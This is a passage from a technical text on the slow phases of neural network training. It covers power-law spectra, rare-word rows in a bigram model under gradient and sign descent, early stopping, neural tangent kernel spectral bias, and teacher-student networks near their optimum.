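Real covariance spectra often have a long tail, in which the eigenvalues keep shrinking with their rank. Suppose that the i-th largest eigenvalue is λ_i = i^(−α), and that the error along its eigenvector initially contributes i^(−β) to the excess loss. A large α means that the curvature drops steeply, and a large β means that the first few directions hold most of the initial loss. For now, let β > 1, so that the total initial loss is finite however many directions there are.

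At rescaled time τ, gradient flow has left direction i with excess loss i^(−β)·exp(−2τi^(−α)). As the moving front of the previous section implies, directions with curvature well above 1/τ have converged and those well below it have hardly started. Curvature 1/τ belongs to rank τ^(1/α). What remains is then roughly the starting loss of every direction beyond that rank:

$$\sum_{i>\tau^{1/\alpha}} i^{-\beta} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta-1}\,\tau^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}$$

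The cut-off is really a smooth one. Integrating the exact expression over i gives the same power of τ with a different constant, where Γ is the gamma function:

$$L(\tau)-L^* \;\approx\; \frac1\alpha\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{\beta-1}{\alpha}\right)(2\tau)^{-(\beta-1)/\alpha}$$

The error along each direction still falls exponentially, but the total error falls more slowly than exponentially because, by the time one group of directions has converged, most of the remaining error is in a flatter group. Each tenfold drop in the loss therefore takes a fixed multiple of all the time spent so far, whereas under exponential decay it would take the same number of steps each time.

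With α = 1 and β = 2 the formula reduces to 1/(2τ), so the loss falls from 0.05 at τ = 10 to 0.005 at τ = 100. At τ = 100, half of the remaining loss is in directions beyond rank 289. Since the loss along a direction is ½λc², the squared distance along direction i starts at 2/i, and over p directions these squared distances sum to about 2 ln p. The general bound of the previous section depends on that sum, and it overestimates the loss by a factor of only about ln p, or roughly ten for 10,000 directions.

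*Convex Quadratics II* derives the same law from a continuous density of eigenvalues and tests it on kernel regression, which is linear regression on features defined by a similarity function. For a smooth target sampled at 200 points, the loss predicted from the measured starting errors fell as t^(−1.8), and the actual loss under gradient descent closely matched this prediction. *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks* (2021) derives power laws in the same way for the kernels of wide networks.

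With finitely many directions, the power law ends once τ passes p^α. By then all but the flattest directions have converged, and the loss falls exponentially at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue. In the example with α = 1 and β = 2, the remaining loss is close to e^(−2τ/p)/(2τ). With 10,000 directions, the loss has fallen to 0.0004 per cent of its starting value by τ = 10,000, so few runs would last long enough for the single flattest direction to matter.

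### When most of the loss is in the tail

If β is below 1, the starting losses sum to about p^(1−β)/(1−β), which grows without limit as the number of directions p increases, and most of this loss is in the high ranks. By time τ, gradient descent has fitted the first τ^(1/α) directions, which held a share of about (τ^(1/α)/p)^(1−β) of the loss. This share is small until τ comes near p^α. At β = 1, every tenfold range of ranks holds about the same amount of loss, so the loss falls by an amount roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time.

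The table gives the percentage of the initial excess loss still left under gradient flow with 10,000 directions and α = 1.

| τ | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 3% | 58% | 93% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 12% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.0004% | 0.5% | 2% |

The three columns have the same eigenvalues and differ only in the starting error, which determines whether a run of length 100 solves the problem or makes little progress. The spectrum alone therefore can't show how much the slow directions matter. The right-hand column is relevant in practice, since Meterez and colleagues estimated α at about 1 and β below 1 in a language model with 150 million parameters.

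### Rare words as slow directions

A linear bigram model of text is an example where the slow directions can be identified. The model predicts the next word from the current word alone. It has one weight W_ij for each pair of words, so a vocabulary of d words needs d² weights. The input is a vector with a 1 in the position of the current word and 0 everywhere else, and training minimises the squared error of the prediction.

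Each example has only one current word, so no two input features are non-zero together and the matrix H is diagonal. Here H is the average of x_k x_k^⊤ without subtracting the mean, since the inputs are not centred. Its entry for word i is π_i, the fraction of examples in which word i is the current word. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, use the diagonal form of H to solve the model exactly. The curvature of the loss with respect to each of the d weights in row i is π_i, and the best value of W_ij is how often word j follows word i. The weights for a rare word converge slowly because few examples have it as the current word, and those examples contribute little to the average gradient.

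Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. With 10,000 words, the 75 most common account for half of the text. At a learning rate of 1/π₁, where π₁ is the frequency of the most common word, gradient descent gets the row for that word right in one step. Each step multiplies the error in the k-th row by 1 − 1/k, so the thousandth word needs about 1,000 steps to lose 63 per cent of its error, and the ten-thousandth needs about 10,000.

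Kunstner and Bach let the exponent vary, with frequencies proportional to k^(−α), and assume that the frequencies of the words after any given word follow a power law with the same exponent, though the order of the words may differ. Each row's starting error is then the same size, so the starting loss of row i is proportional to its frequency, which is the case β = α. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, assume only that the sum of squared next-word frequencies is the same after every word.

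The number of steps that gradient descent takes to bring the excess loss down to a fraction ε of its starting value depends sharply on α:

- Above 1, it is proportional to (1/ε)^(α/(α−1)) and does not depend on the vocabulary size. This is the power law above with β = α.
- Below 1, it grows as d^α·log(1/ε).
- At 1, which is Zipf's law, it grows as d^(1−ε).

Standard worst-case bounds are of little use at α = 1 because they guarantee no progress until the number of steps is comparable to d, while halving the excess loss takes only about √d steps. For d = 32,000, the limiting formula ½d^(1−ε) gives about 90 steps to halve the excess loss and about 5,700 to reduce it to a tenth. Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.935 and 0.944 on two collections of English text, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText. Both are just below 1, where the number of steps needed depends on the vocabulary size.

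### Sign descent

Sign descent replaces each component of the gradient with its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount η at each step, however small its gradient. Kunstner and Bach study it as a simple stand-in for Adam, the optimiser most language models are trained with. Under sign descent, the weights for rare words approach their targets as fast as the weights for common words.

With fixed-size steps, a weight that has reached its target keeps jumping back and forth across it, with an error of about η/2. A row has d weights, and in most rows nearly all the targets are tiny, so the squared errors add up to about dη²/4. To keep this sum small, η has to be of order 1/√d, and the largest target in a row then takes about √d steps to reach. This leads to the theorem's result that, for Zipf's law, sign descent with the best fixed step needs a number of steps proportional to √(d/ε).

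For d = 32,000, the formulas give about 70 steps to halve the excess loss, compared with 90 for gradient descent, and about 210 steps to reduce it to a tenth, compared with 5,700. Kunstner and Bach quote a hundredfold speed-up at common vocabulary sizes, which is about what the powers of d alone give for small ε. With the constants included, the speed-up for reducing the excess loss to a tenth is about 27-fold.

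They tested the predictions on OpenWebText with four vocabularies of 1,000 to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). After they fitted one constant for each method, the number of steps grew with vocabulary size as predicted. The loss curves matched the predictions less closely, and they note that convergence to the limit can be slow at α = 1.

Sign descent is not always faster than gradient descent. If α exceeds 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs does not depend on vocabulary size, while sign descent still needs about √d steps. Its advantage at α = 1 also depends on the Hessian being diagonal, so that each slow direction corresponds to a single weight. Under sign descent, the weights that start furthest from their targets reach them last, whatever their curvature.

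This model is very simple. Its solution can be found by counting word pairs, it uses a squared loss, unlike language models, and Kunstner and Bach computed its gradients exactly. It shows that Zipf's law is enough to produce a long slow phase, but not that every slow phase in a language model comes from rare words. Enoch and Dohmatob describe another cause. They represent each word by N fixed random numbers, with N smaller than d, and fit the remaining weights optimally. Even then, most of the excess error is on words rarer than a threshold frequency, which falls as N grows. Limited width therefore leaves much the same words unlearned as limited training time does, but more training would not help.

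### What late progress buys

Rare words are slow to learn, and the data also contain little information about them. WikiText-2 has about two million tokens and a vocabulary of about 33,000. Under Zipf's law, its rarest words would each appear about six times, so the model's late progress on their rows consists of fitting next-word frequencies to about six examples per word.

Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, a study first released in 2017, worked out the general effect. They let a fixed linear "teacher" generate the targets, added random noise, and trained a linear "student" from zero weights by gradient flow. Let s² be the variance of the noise and c the teacher's weight along an eigenvector with curvature λ. In the notation used here, the student's expected squared error along that direction is

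$$c^2 e^{-2\lambda\tau} + \frac{s^2}{n\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\tau}\right)^2$$

The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and it falls to zero. The second is what it has learned from the noise, and it rises from zero to s²/(nλ). This limit is largest along the flattest directions, where the inputs vary so little that fitting a small random error in the targets takes a large change in the weights.

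With 100 examples, s = 1 and c = 1, training along a direction with curvature 1 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.01. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, training increases it from 1 to 10, so not training along that direction would be better. The training loss falls in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the increase.

How much the weight error along a flat direction raises the error on new data depends on why the direction is flat. If the inputs vary little along it, as when data lie near a surface, new inputs will too, and even a large weight error hardly affects predictions. If the direction is flat only because the sample is small, new inputs vary along it by normal amounts, so the weight error fully affects predictions. Advani and colleagues studied the second case, using independent inputs of equal true variance, whose spectrum Le Cun and colleagues had computed.

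In this setting, small non-zero eigenvalues are most common when there is about one example per parameter. Test error after long training is worst at this ratio, and Le Cun's learning time also peaks there. With far fewer examples than parameters, many eigenvalues are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. The student's weights don't change along the zero-eigenvalue directions, which the paper calls a frozen subspace, so the student can't fit noise there. The harm therefore comes from the many nearly flat directions that appear at about one example per parameter, not from having few examples per parameter in itself. Simulations with 300 inputs and 150, 300 and 600 examples agreed closely with the formulas.

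Stopping early helps because the directions that fit the most noise are also the last to be learned. The best time to stop for a single direction is

$$\tau = \frac1\lambda \log\!\left(1+\frac{n\lambda c^2}{s^2}\right)$$

For small λ, the best stopping time approaches nc²/s², which does not depend on λ, so one stopping time works about equally well for all the very flat directions. The best stopping time is earlier for sharper directions, but training them longer adds little error.

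In the long-tail example, suppose that α = 1, β = 2 and there are 1,000 directions, that new inputs vary as the training inputs do, and that fitting the noise completely adds 0.0001 to the test loss for each direction. Only the first 100 directions start with more loss than that, so only they are worth fitting fully. Stopping at τ of about 60 leaves an excess test loss of about 0.015. Training to the end raises it to 0.1, even though the training loss falls throughout. If the noise were a hundred times weaker, all 1,000 directions would be worth fitting and there would be little reason to stop early. Whether the slow directions are worth the training time therefore depends on the amount of noise and data as well as on the curvature.

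Advani and colleagues compared early stopping with ridge regression (L2 regularisation), which penalises the squared size of the weights. Ridge regression is the best possible method in their setting when the penalty has the right strength. Early stopping came within 3 per cent of it, provided the student started with small weights. It does worse with large starting weights, because errors along frozen directions never go away and errors along slow directions remain when training stops.

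They also used 300 examples to train the output layer of networks whose first layer was random and fixed. Training too long again did the most harm when there were about as many hidden units as examples. With early stopping, the best network was the largest they tried, which had 16,326 hidden units.

Their result for early stopping is an average over random teachers and random inputs. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved a guarantee for each individual problem, as long as the targets are a linear function of the inputs plus noise and the inputs satisfy some technical conditions. If the stopping time is inversely proportional to the ridge penalty, early-stopped gradient descent has excess test error at most a constant times that of ridge regression. On some problems its excess error is smaller by a factor that grows as a power of the number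 of examples, even when ridge regression uses the best penalty.

A plausible reason is that gradient descent with early stopping removes more of the error along sharp directions than a penalty does. A penalty of strength γ leaves a fraction γ/(λ + γ) of the error along a direction with curvature λ, whereas gradient flow stopped at τ = 1/γ leaves e^(−λ/γ). For a direction ten times as curved as γ, this is 9 per cent against 0.005 per cent. Gradient descent can therefore limit how closely it fits the flat directions and still fit the sharp ones accurately.

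Stopping early is not always the best way to avoid fitting noise. Wu and colleagues also constructed problems on which one pass of stochastic gradient descent with a decaying step size beats gradient descent stopped at the best possible time, again by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples. They proved that this can't happen when the eigenvalues decay quickly and without abrupt gaps, as in every power-law spectrum with α above 1. Their guarantee doesn't cover Zipf's law, where α is 1 and the total variance of the inputs grows without limit as the number of directions increases.

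## Wide neural networks that behave like linear models

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the results for linear regression don't apply to it directly. They apply approximately when the weights move so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with them. Write f(x; θ) for the output on an input x, and θ₀ for the starting weights. To first order,

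$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is a linear regression model. It has one feature per weight, the sensitivity of the output to that weight at the start of training, and it fits the difference between the targets and the starting network's outputs.

### Why very wide networks barely move

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit has an incoming weight vector w_r and an output weight a_r that stays at +1 or −1:

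$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max(0,\, w_r\cdot x)$$

The function max(0, ·) is called the ReLU. If the inputs have length 1, moving every w_r by about 1/√m in the helpful direction changes the output by about 1, because each of the m units contributes about 1/m. The starting weights are of order 1, so with 10,000 units each w_r moves by about 1 per cent of its size. Few units then switch on or off, and the features stay nearly the same.

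Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved a version of this for fully connected networks of any depth. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of two inputs' feature vectors:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a gradient step on x′ changes the output on x. The kernel is random at the start because the weights are. As the hidden layers get wider, it converges to a fixed function that depends on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the starting weights, and its change during training shrinks to zero. In an experiment with four-layer networks, 200 steps of gradient descent visibly enlarged the kernel at width 500 and hardly changed it at width 10,000.

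### How each part of the error decays

Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples, with r_k = f(x_k) − y_k. Let J be the matrix whose k-th row is the feature vector of x_k. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient is Jᵀr/n. A gradient descent step changes the weights by −ηJᵀr/n, and this changes the outputs by J times that amount. The errors therefore follow

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta K)\,r_t, \qquad K = \frac1n JJ^\top$$

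K is the kernel evaluated at every pair of training inputs and divided by n. Let u_i be its eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern of errors across the training set, and let a_i be the starting error along u_i. Then

$$L(\theta_t) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i a_i^2\,(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}$$

As in linear regression, each pattern decays independently, at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Under gradient flow, the error along u_i shrinks as e^(−λ_iτ). The eigenvalue appears once in each term here, but twice in the formula for the quadratic bowl, because a_i measures error in the outputs instead of the weights.

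Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is nearly the same error on every image, and gradient flow removes 63 per cent of it by τ = 22. Removing the same share of the second pattern takes until τ = 926. To test the formula, they chose a target that differed from the starting network only along the second pattern and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Less error spread into other patterns in the wider networks. The narrower networks converged faster than the widest one, which they thought might be due to the narrower networks' kernels growing during training.

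### One set of eigenvalues for two matrices

K has one row per example and acts on errors. The Gauss–Newton matrix G = JᵀJ/n has one row per weight, and it is the Hessian of the linear model. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose Ku = λu, with λ above zero. Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

$$\frac1n J^\top J\,(J^\top u) = \lambda\,(J^\top u)$$

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue. It can't be zero, since its squared length is nλ times that of u. The same argument with J in place of Jᵀ turns every eigenvector of G with a non-zero eigenvalue into one of K.

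A pattern of errors that gradient descent reduces slowly therefore corresponds to a low-curvature direction in the weights. As in linear regression, n examples give curvature to at most n weight directions.

The Hessian of the actual network has a second part, which multiplies each error by the second derivatives of the output. This part vanishes where the network fits the data exactly, as Couto and colleagues note for their teacher-student networks, so the kernel's eigenvalues are the true curvatures there. If the smallest kernel eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive value throughout training, the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

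### Rapidly varying functions come last

At each training input, K averages the errors at all the inputs, usually giving the most weight to similar ones. Errors of the same sign at neighbouring inputs add up, so the output changes quickly, but errors that flip sign from one input to the next mostly cancel. The slow directions are therefore functions that vary rapidly with the input.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are sine waves. If the units have bias terms (constants added to their inputs), the eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles falls as 1/k² once k is large. By their formula, a wave with 10 cycles takes about 217 times as long to learn as a wave with one. On the surface of an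 ordinary sphere, the eigenvalue falls roughly as 1/k³.

They tested this by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5 per cent of its starting value. The shallow networks had 4,000 hidden units for the circle and 16,000 for the sphere, and the deep ones had 256 units per layer. Training time grew as a power of k, and the table gives the exponents.

| Inputs | Network | Predicted power | Measured power |
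|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Two layers, no bias, even k only | 2 | 2.15 |
| Circle | Two layers, with bias | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Five hidden layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Ten hidden layers, skip connections | 2 | 2.11 |
| Sphere | Two layers, no bias, even k only | 3 | 2.74 |
| Sphere | Two layers, with bias | 3 | 2.87 |
| Sphere | Ten hidden layers, skip connections | 3 | 3.13 |

Low frequencies are usually learned quickly because they usually have large eigenvalues, but they are learned slowly when their eigenvalues are small. This happens in networks without bias, whose kernel has an eigenvalue of zero for every odd k from 3 upwards. A wave with 3 cycles is therefore harder for them to learn than one with 40. When Basri and colleagues trained such a network on 51 points from a wave with 3 cycles, it matched the points but interpolated poorly between them.

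Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. The network learned the low frequencies first when all the waves had the same amplitude. It still did so when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest, so the highest frequency contributed 100 times as much to the starting loss as the lowest. This tendency is called spectral bias.

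In the kernel theory, the bias depends on the activation function. For ReLU, the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency, but for infinitely smooth activation functions they fall exponentially, as *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) points out. A fixed amount of training therefore fits low frequencies and leaves high ones mostly unlearned. If the time needed to learn frequency k grows as k², training for a hundred times as many steps reaches frequencies only ten times as high. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) applies this to networks that stand in for physical simulations, where fine detail can matter. Feeding the network sine waves of the input can flatten the kernel's spectrum, but this helps reliably only if the relevant frequencies are known beforehand.

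Changing the loss can also alter the order in which a network learns different frequencies. Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, replaced the squared error with a Sobolev norm, which weights errors differently at different frequencies. Depending on the weighting, this could strengthen, cancel or reverse the bias toward low frequencies. The method resembles preconditioning, which also changes which directions converge slowly.

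Wide networks also learn more slowly where training data is sparse, because few examples there contribute to the gradient, as with rare words in the bigram model. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) found that, for inputs with d coordinates on a unit sphere, the time to learn a function of frequency k near a point grows as k^d divided by the density of training data there. They proved this for the circle and supported it with experiments in higher dimensions.

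### Why networks fit true labels faster than random ones

A large enough network can fit random labels, but it takes longer to fit them than the true ones. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, explained the difference with the loss formula above. If the starting outputs are close to zero, the starting error along u_i is approximately the component of the labels along u_i. The eigenvalues depend on the inputs but not the labels, so only these components can differ between true and random labels.

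They computed the components for pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Gradient descent was slower on the random labels, and slowest on labels they constructed to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

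In the previous section's power-law example, with 1,000 eigenvalues falling as 1/i, gradient flow leaves 0.25 per cent of the loss at τ = 100 if the starting loss falls as 1/i² across the eigendirections, but 57 per cent if it is spread evenly.

Labels that take longer to fit also require the weights to move further. In the linear model, the squared distance from the starting weights to the solution is the sum of a_i²/(nλ_i) over the patterns. Arora and colleagues proved a bound on test error whose main term is this distance times √(2/n). The bound tracked the measured test error as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. However, their theorems apply only to extremely wide networks. The width required for the loss formula grows at least as the seventh power of the number of examples, or 10²¹ for a thousand examples, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks people train.

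The patterns a network learns slowly are therefore often noise. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the labels of two MNIST digit classes and measured error on held-out images against the true labels. A low-frequency wave raised the lowest held-out error reached during training, but a high-frequency wave barely did, because the network learned the true labels before the wave and the held-out error rose only later.

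Early stopping is less effective when data are unevenly spread. In an example by Basri and colleagues, the network took 40 epochs (passes over the data) to learn a smooth signal where data were sparse, and by then it had learned most of the rapid variation where data were dense. If that variation had been noise, no single stopping time would have suited both regions.

### Predicting the loss curve from the kernel

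The power law for the loss in the previous section relied on two assumed exponents, one for the eigenvalues and one for the starting loss along each eigenvector. Velikanov and Yarotsky calculated both exponents for wide ReLU networks in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*.

The eigenvalue exponent comes from a kink in the ReLU kernel at x′ = x, where the kernel has a sharp point like the graph of −|x − x′|. It is smooth everywhere else. The less smooth a kernel is, the more slowly its eigenvalues fall. For inputs that fill d dimensions, the i-th eigenvalue of the ReLU kernel falls as i^(−(1+1/d)). This agrees with the results on frequency. About k^d independent waves have frequency below k, so the i-th eigenvalue belongs to a frequency k of about i^(1/d) and falls as 1/k^(d+1). The power is 2 for a circle, which is one-dimensional, and 3 for the surface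 of a sphere, which is two-dimensional.

The other exponent depends on the target. For a function that is 1 inside some region and 0 outside, as in a simple two-class problem, the loss falls as t^(−1/(d+1)). For a smoother target, drawn from a randomly initialised wide network, it falls as t^(−3/(d+1)). With two-dimensional inputs, a tenfold drop in the loss takes 1,000 times as long for the first target and 10 times as long for the second. With four-dimensional inputs, the factors are 100,000 and about 46.

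Velikanov and Yarotsky tested the predictions on 10,000 points from a lopsided mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, in two and four dimensions, using networks 3,000 units wide. The experiments confirmed the power laws. The theory also gives the constant in front of the power of t, so it predicted the height of each curve as well as its slope. Depth did not change the exponents, and calculations with the kernels of deeper networks on three-dimensional data agreed with this.

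These rates are for infinitely many training points. With a finite number, the smallest eigenvalue eventually sets the convergence rate, as in linear regression and as *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes for fixed kernels.

### When the kernel changes during training

The kernel of a network of practical width changes during training. Meterez and colleagues note that it changes rapidly as the network learns features, and in their language model a linear approximation made early in training was accurate for at most 0.3 per cent of the run. The starting kernel therefore can't predict the whole loss curve of such a network, but the network could still learn functions in roughly the same order, and its loss could still follow the same power law.

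In an experiment in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021), a small convolutional network trained on a two-dimensional classification problem learned the low frequencies of the class boundary first and added higher ones over 10,000 epochs. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also found spectral bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the overall frequency of the learned function while lowering it near the examples of each class.

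*Spectral Reach* (2026) compares networks that learn features with linear models trained on frozen ones, and measures how much of the loss gradient lies along patterns with large kernel eigenvalues. This amount fell by orders of magnitude during training, as expected if learning moves from large eigenvalues to small ones. The networks that learned features progressed to smaller eigenvalues than the frozen models did. According to the paper, this is because the changing features reshape the kernel's spectrum in a way that lets learning continue. Feature learning therefore preserves the general order, but it may let a network learn functions that were out of reach under its starting kernel.

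Low frequency may also be too narrow a description of what networks learn first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) analyses very deep networks whose kernel stays nearly fixed, and finds that the kernel's eigenvectors line up with the main directions of variation in the data. These networks therefore learn those directions first, much as linear regression does, and the preference for low frequencies is a special case that depends on how the inputs are represented.

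Less of this evidence concerns the exponents. The deep networks in the table above were only 256 units wide, and their training times still grew with frequency at close to the predicted rate. Velikanov and Yarotsky also considered the mean-field regime, which scales the network's output differently and in which the kernel changes substantially during training. They showed that the kernel keeps its kink for any sufficiently smooth and rapidly decaying distribution of final weights, so the eigenvalue exponent stays at 1 + 1/d. Feature learning can therefore change the constants without changing the power law. This argument covers two-layer ReLU networks, and they compared it with an experiment on four-dimensional inputs.

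*Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) tests the predictions on a tiny transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It trains only the last layer with a squared loss, which makes the problem exactly linear regression. The low end of the feature covariance spectrum predicts the slopes of the training and test loss. Because the features are frozen, the experiment can't show whether the same slopes would appear if the features were learned too. The paper also calculates that the kernel theory's exponent, 1/(d+1) for d-dimensional inputs, would be as small as 0.07 to 0.15 only if the inputs behaved as if they had about 6 to 13 dimensions.

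## A small network started near its optimum

A very wide network behaves almost linearly because its weights barely move during training. A narrow network can too, but only near the end of training, when its weights are already close to their final values. Couto and colleagues studied this last stage on its own by starting their networks near the optimum.

### A noisy copy of the teacher

Their networks have N_i inputs, one hidden layer of N_h units, no bias terms and a single output:

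$$y = W_2\, g(W_1 x)$$

Here W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers, g is the activation function, and the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. Couto and colleagues drew a teacher network's weights at random, copied them into a student network of the same shape, added noise, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. They knew where the minimum was, so they could compute its Hessian before training began.

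In the simplest case g is the identity and the output is a linear function of the input. The loss is still not quadratic in the weights, because the two layers multiply each other. The neural tangent kernel gives a short route to the Hessian at the minimum:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \|W_2\|^2\; x\cdot x' + (W_1x)\cdot(W_1x')$$

The first term comes from the sensitivity to W₁ and the second from the sensitivity to W₂. With standard normal inputs, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are then

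$$\lambda_j = \|W_2\|^2 + s_j^2, \qquad j = 1,\dots,N_i$$

where the s_j are the singular values of W₁, the factors by which it stretches N_i perpendicular input directions. (If there are more inputs than hidden units, some of these factors are zero.) Each eigenvalue has two parts because the student can correct its response to an input direction through either layer.

The remaining eigenvalues are all zero. A student with 10 inputs and 20 hidden units has (10 + 1) × 20 = 220 parameters but only 10 non-zero eigenvalues, because ten numbers can specify any linear function of ten inputs.

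The teacher's weights are scaled so that ‖W₂‖² is close to 1 in a large network, and every non-zero eigenvalue is at least ‖W₂‖². If N_i and N_h are equal and large, s_j² ranges from 0 to 4, so the non-zero eigenvalues lie between about 1 and 5. This gives a condition number of about 5, compared with 100 for the three-parameter bowl. The network is therefore a mild test, because its slow directions are not much slower than its fast ones.

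Couto and colleagues plotted the student's loss against rescaled time τ, next to the curve A·exp(−2λ_min τ), where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which they had already computed. The loss fell faster than the curve at first, while the sharper directions still contributed, and then followed it. They chose A so that the curve would meet the loss at the final time, so the plot tests only the decay rate. They could also have predicted A from the starting noise along the flattest eigenvectors.

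Training used stochastic gradient descent, but gradient noise did not stop the exponential decline. A student that matches the teacher on every input has zero gradient on every batch, so the noise fades as the student approaches the minimum. Ordinary data rarely allow such an exact match.

### A pile of eigenvalues near zero

Couto and colleagues report this check only for the linear network, whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is far enough from zero that numerical error cannot hide it. Student networks with nonlinear activation functions have much smaller eigenvalues. The researchers computed the spectra of these networks but did not compare them with a loss curve.

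With the quadratic activation g(z) = z + z², most eigenvalues are near zero, and they get closer to zero as the network grows. One eigenvalue is far larger than the rest and grows with the network. A student with 10 inputs and 10 hidden units has 110 parameters and 65 non-zero eigenvalues, 10 for the linear part of the function and 55 for products of pairs of inputs.

The error function, erf(z/√2), is a smooth S-shaped curve. In every network examined with this activation, the Hessian had full rank, so none of its eigenvalues were zero. Most were still in a pile that moved towards zero as the network grew, while a separate group, one for each hidden unit, stayed away from zero. In a student with 10 inputs and 10 hidden units, that leaves 100 of the 110 eigenvalues in the pile.

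Near-cancellation between hidden units probably explains much of this pile. The first-layer weights of two units can change so that their effects on the output cancel wherever both units respond linearly. The output then changes only through the curved part of the error function. For typical output weights, the curvature along such a direction is about 0.05/N_h, while the separate group starts at roughly 0.3.

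In a larger student with thousands of eigenvalues close to zero, progressively smaller eigenvalues would set the pace for a very long time before the smallest one did, as in linear regression.

Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, followed a student with this activation to the end of training. They fixed the output weights, gave student and teacher equal numbers of hidden units, and used inputs whose variance falls with rank i as i^(−α), with α above 1. When they linearised the learning equations around the optimum, each input variance λ produced two decay rates, proportional to (2 + √3)λ and (2 − √3)λ. The second is about 14 times slower and determines the error late in training.

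With two hidden units, changes that raise one unit's weights and lower the other's by the same amount decay at the slow rate because their effects on the output nearly cancel. Summing the exponentials over all the input variances gives an error that falls as τ^(−(α−1)/α), as in linear regression when every direction starts at the same distance from its target. In simulations with 40 hidden units and 512 inputs, the error followed this power law late in training.

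Those simulations began from tiny random weights instead of a copy of the teacher, and such runs can have another slow phase before the student gets near the minimum. In this phase, all the hidden units compute nearly the same thing, and the error hardly falls until they start to differ. Worschech and Rosenow found that giving the inputs more distinct variances shortens this plateau but slows the final convergence. A student that starts as a noisy copy of the teacher skips the plateau.

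A student may also have more hidden units than its teacher. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case. Suppose a student replaces one hidden unit with two copies, each with half the original output weight. The function stays the same, but the effective curvature along the incoming weights halves and the curvature along the outgoing weights doubles. If these curvatures were originally 100 and 1 and the weights did not interact, the condition number would fall from 100 to 25. Splitting also adds directions of exactly zero curvature.

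Sareen and colleagues trained a student of width 3 to match a teacher of width 2, and its eigenvalues agreed with this theory to within 0.2 per cent. In a larger experiment, with a teacher of width 8 and students of width 8 to 64, wider students had smaller condition numbers and converged in fewer steps. This fits the claim that low curvature sets the pace, but the wider students may also have converged faster because they started closer to a minimum. Sareen and colleagues calculated that, beyond a certain width, extra units make it more likely that a random start lies close to a minimum.

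### Almost every path ends up along the flattest direction

Linearising around a minimum leaves out the higher-order terms of the loss. Bégout and colleagues proved that, for a large class of non-convex functions, these terms don't divert the parameters. The function must have three continuous derivatives and grow without limit far from the origin. At every critical point (where the gradient is zero), the eigenvalues of the Hessian must be non-zero and all different. The function may have any number of minima and saddles.

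Under these assumptions, almost every path of gradient flow converges to a local minimum and lines up with its flattest direction.

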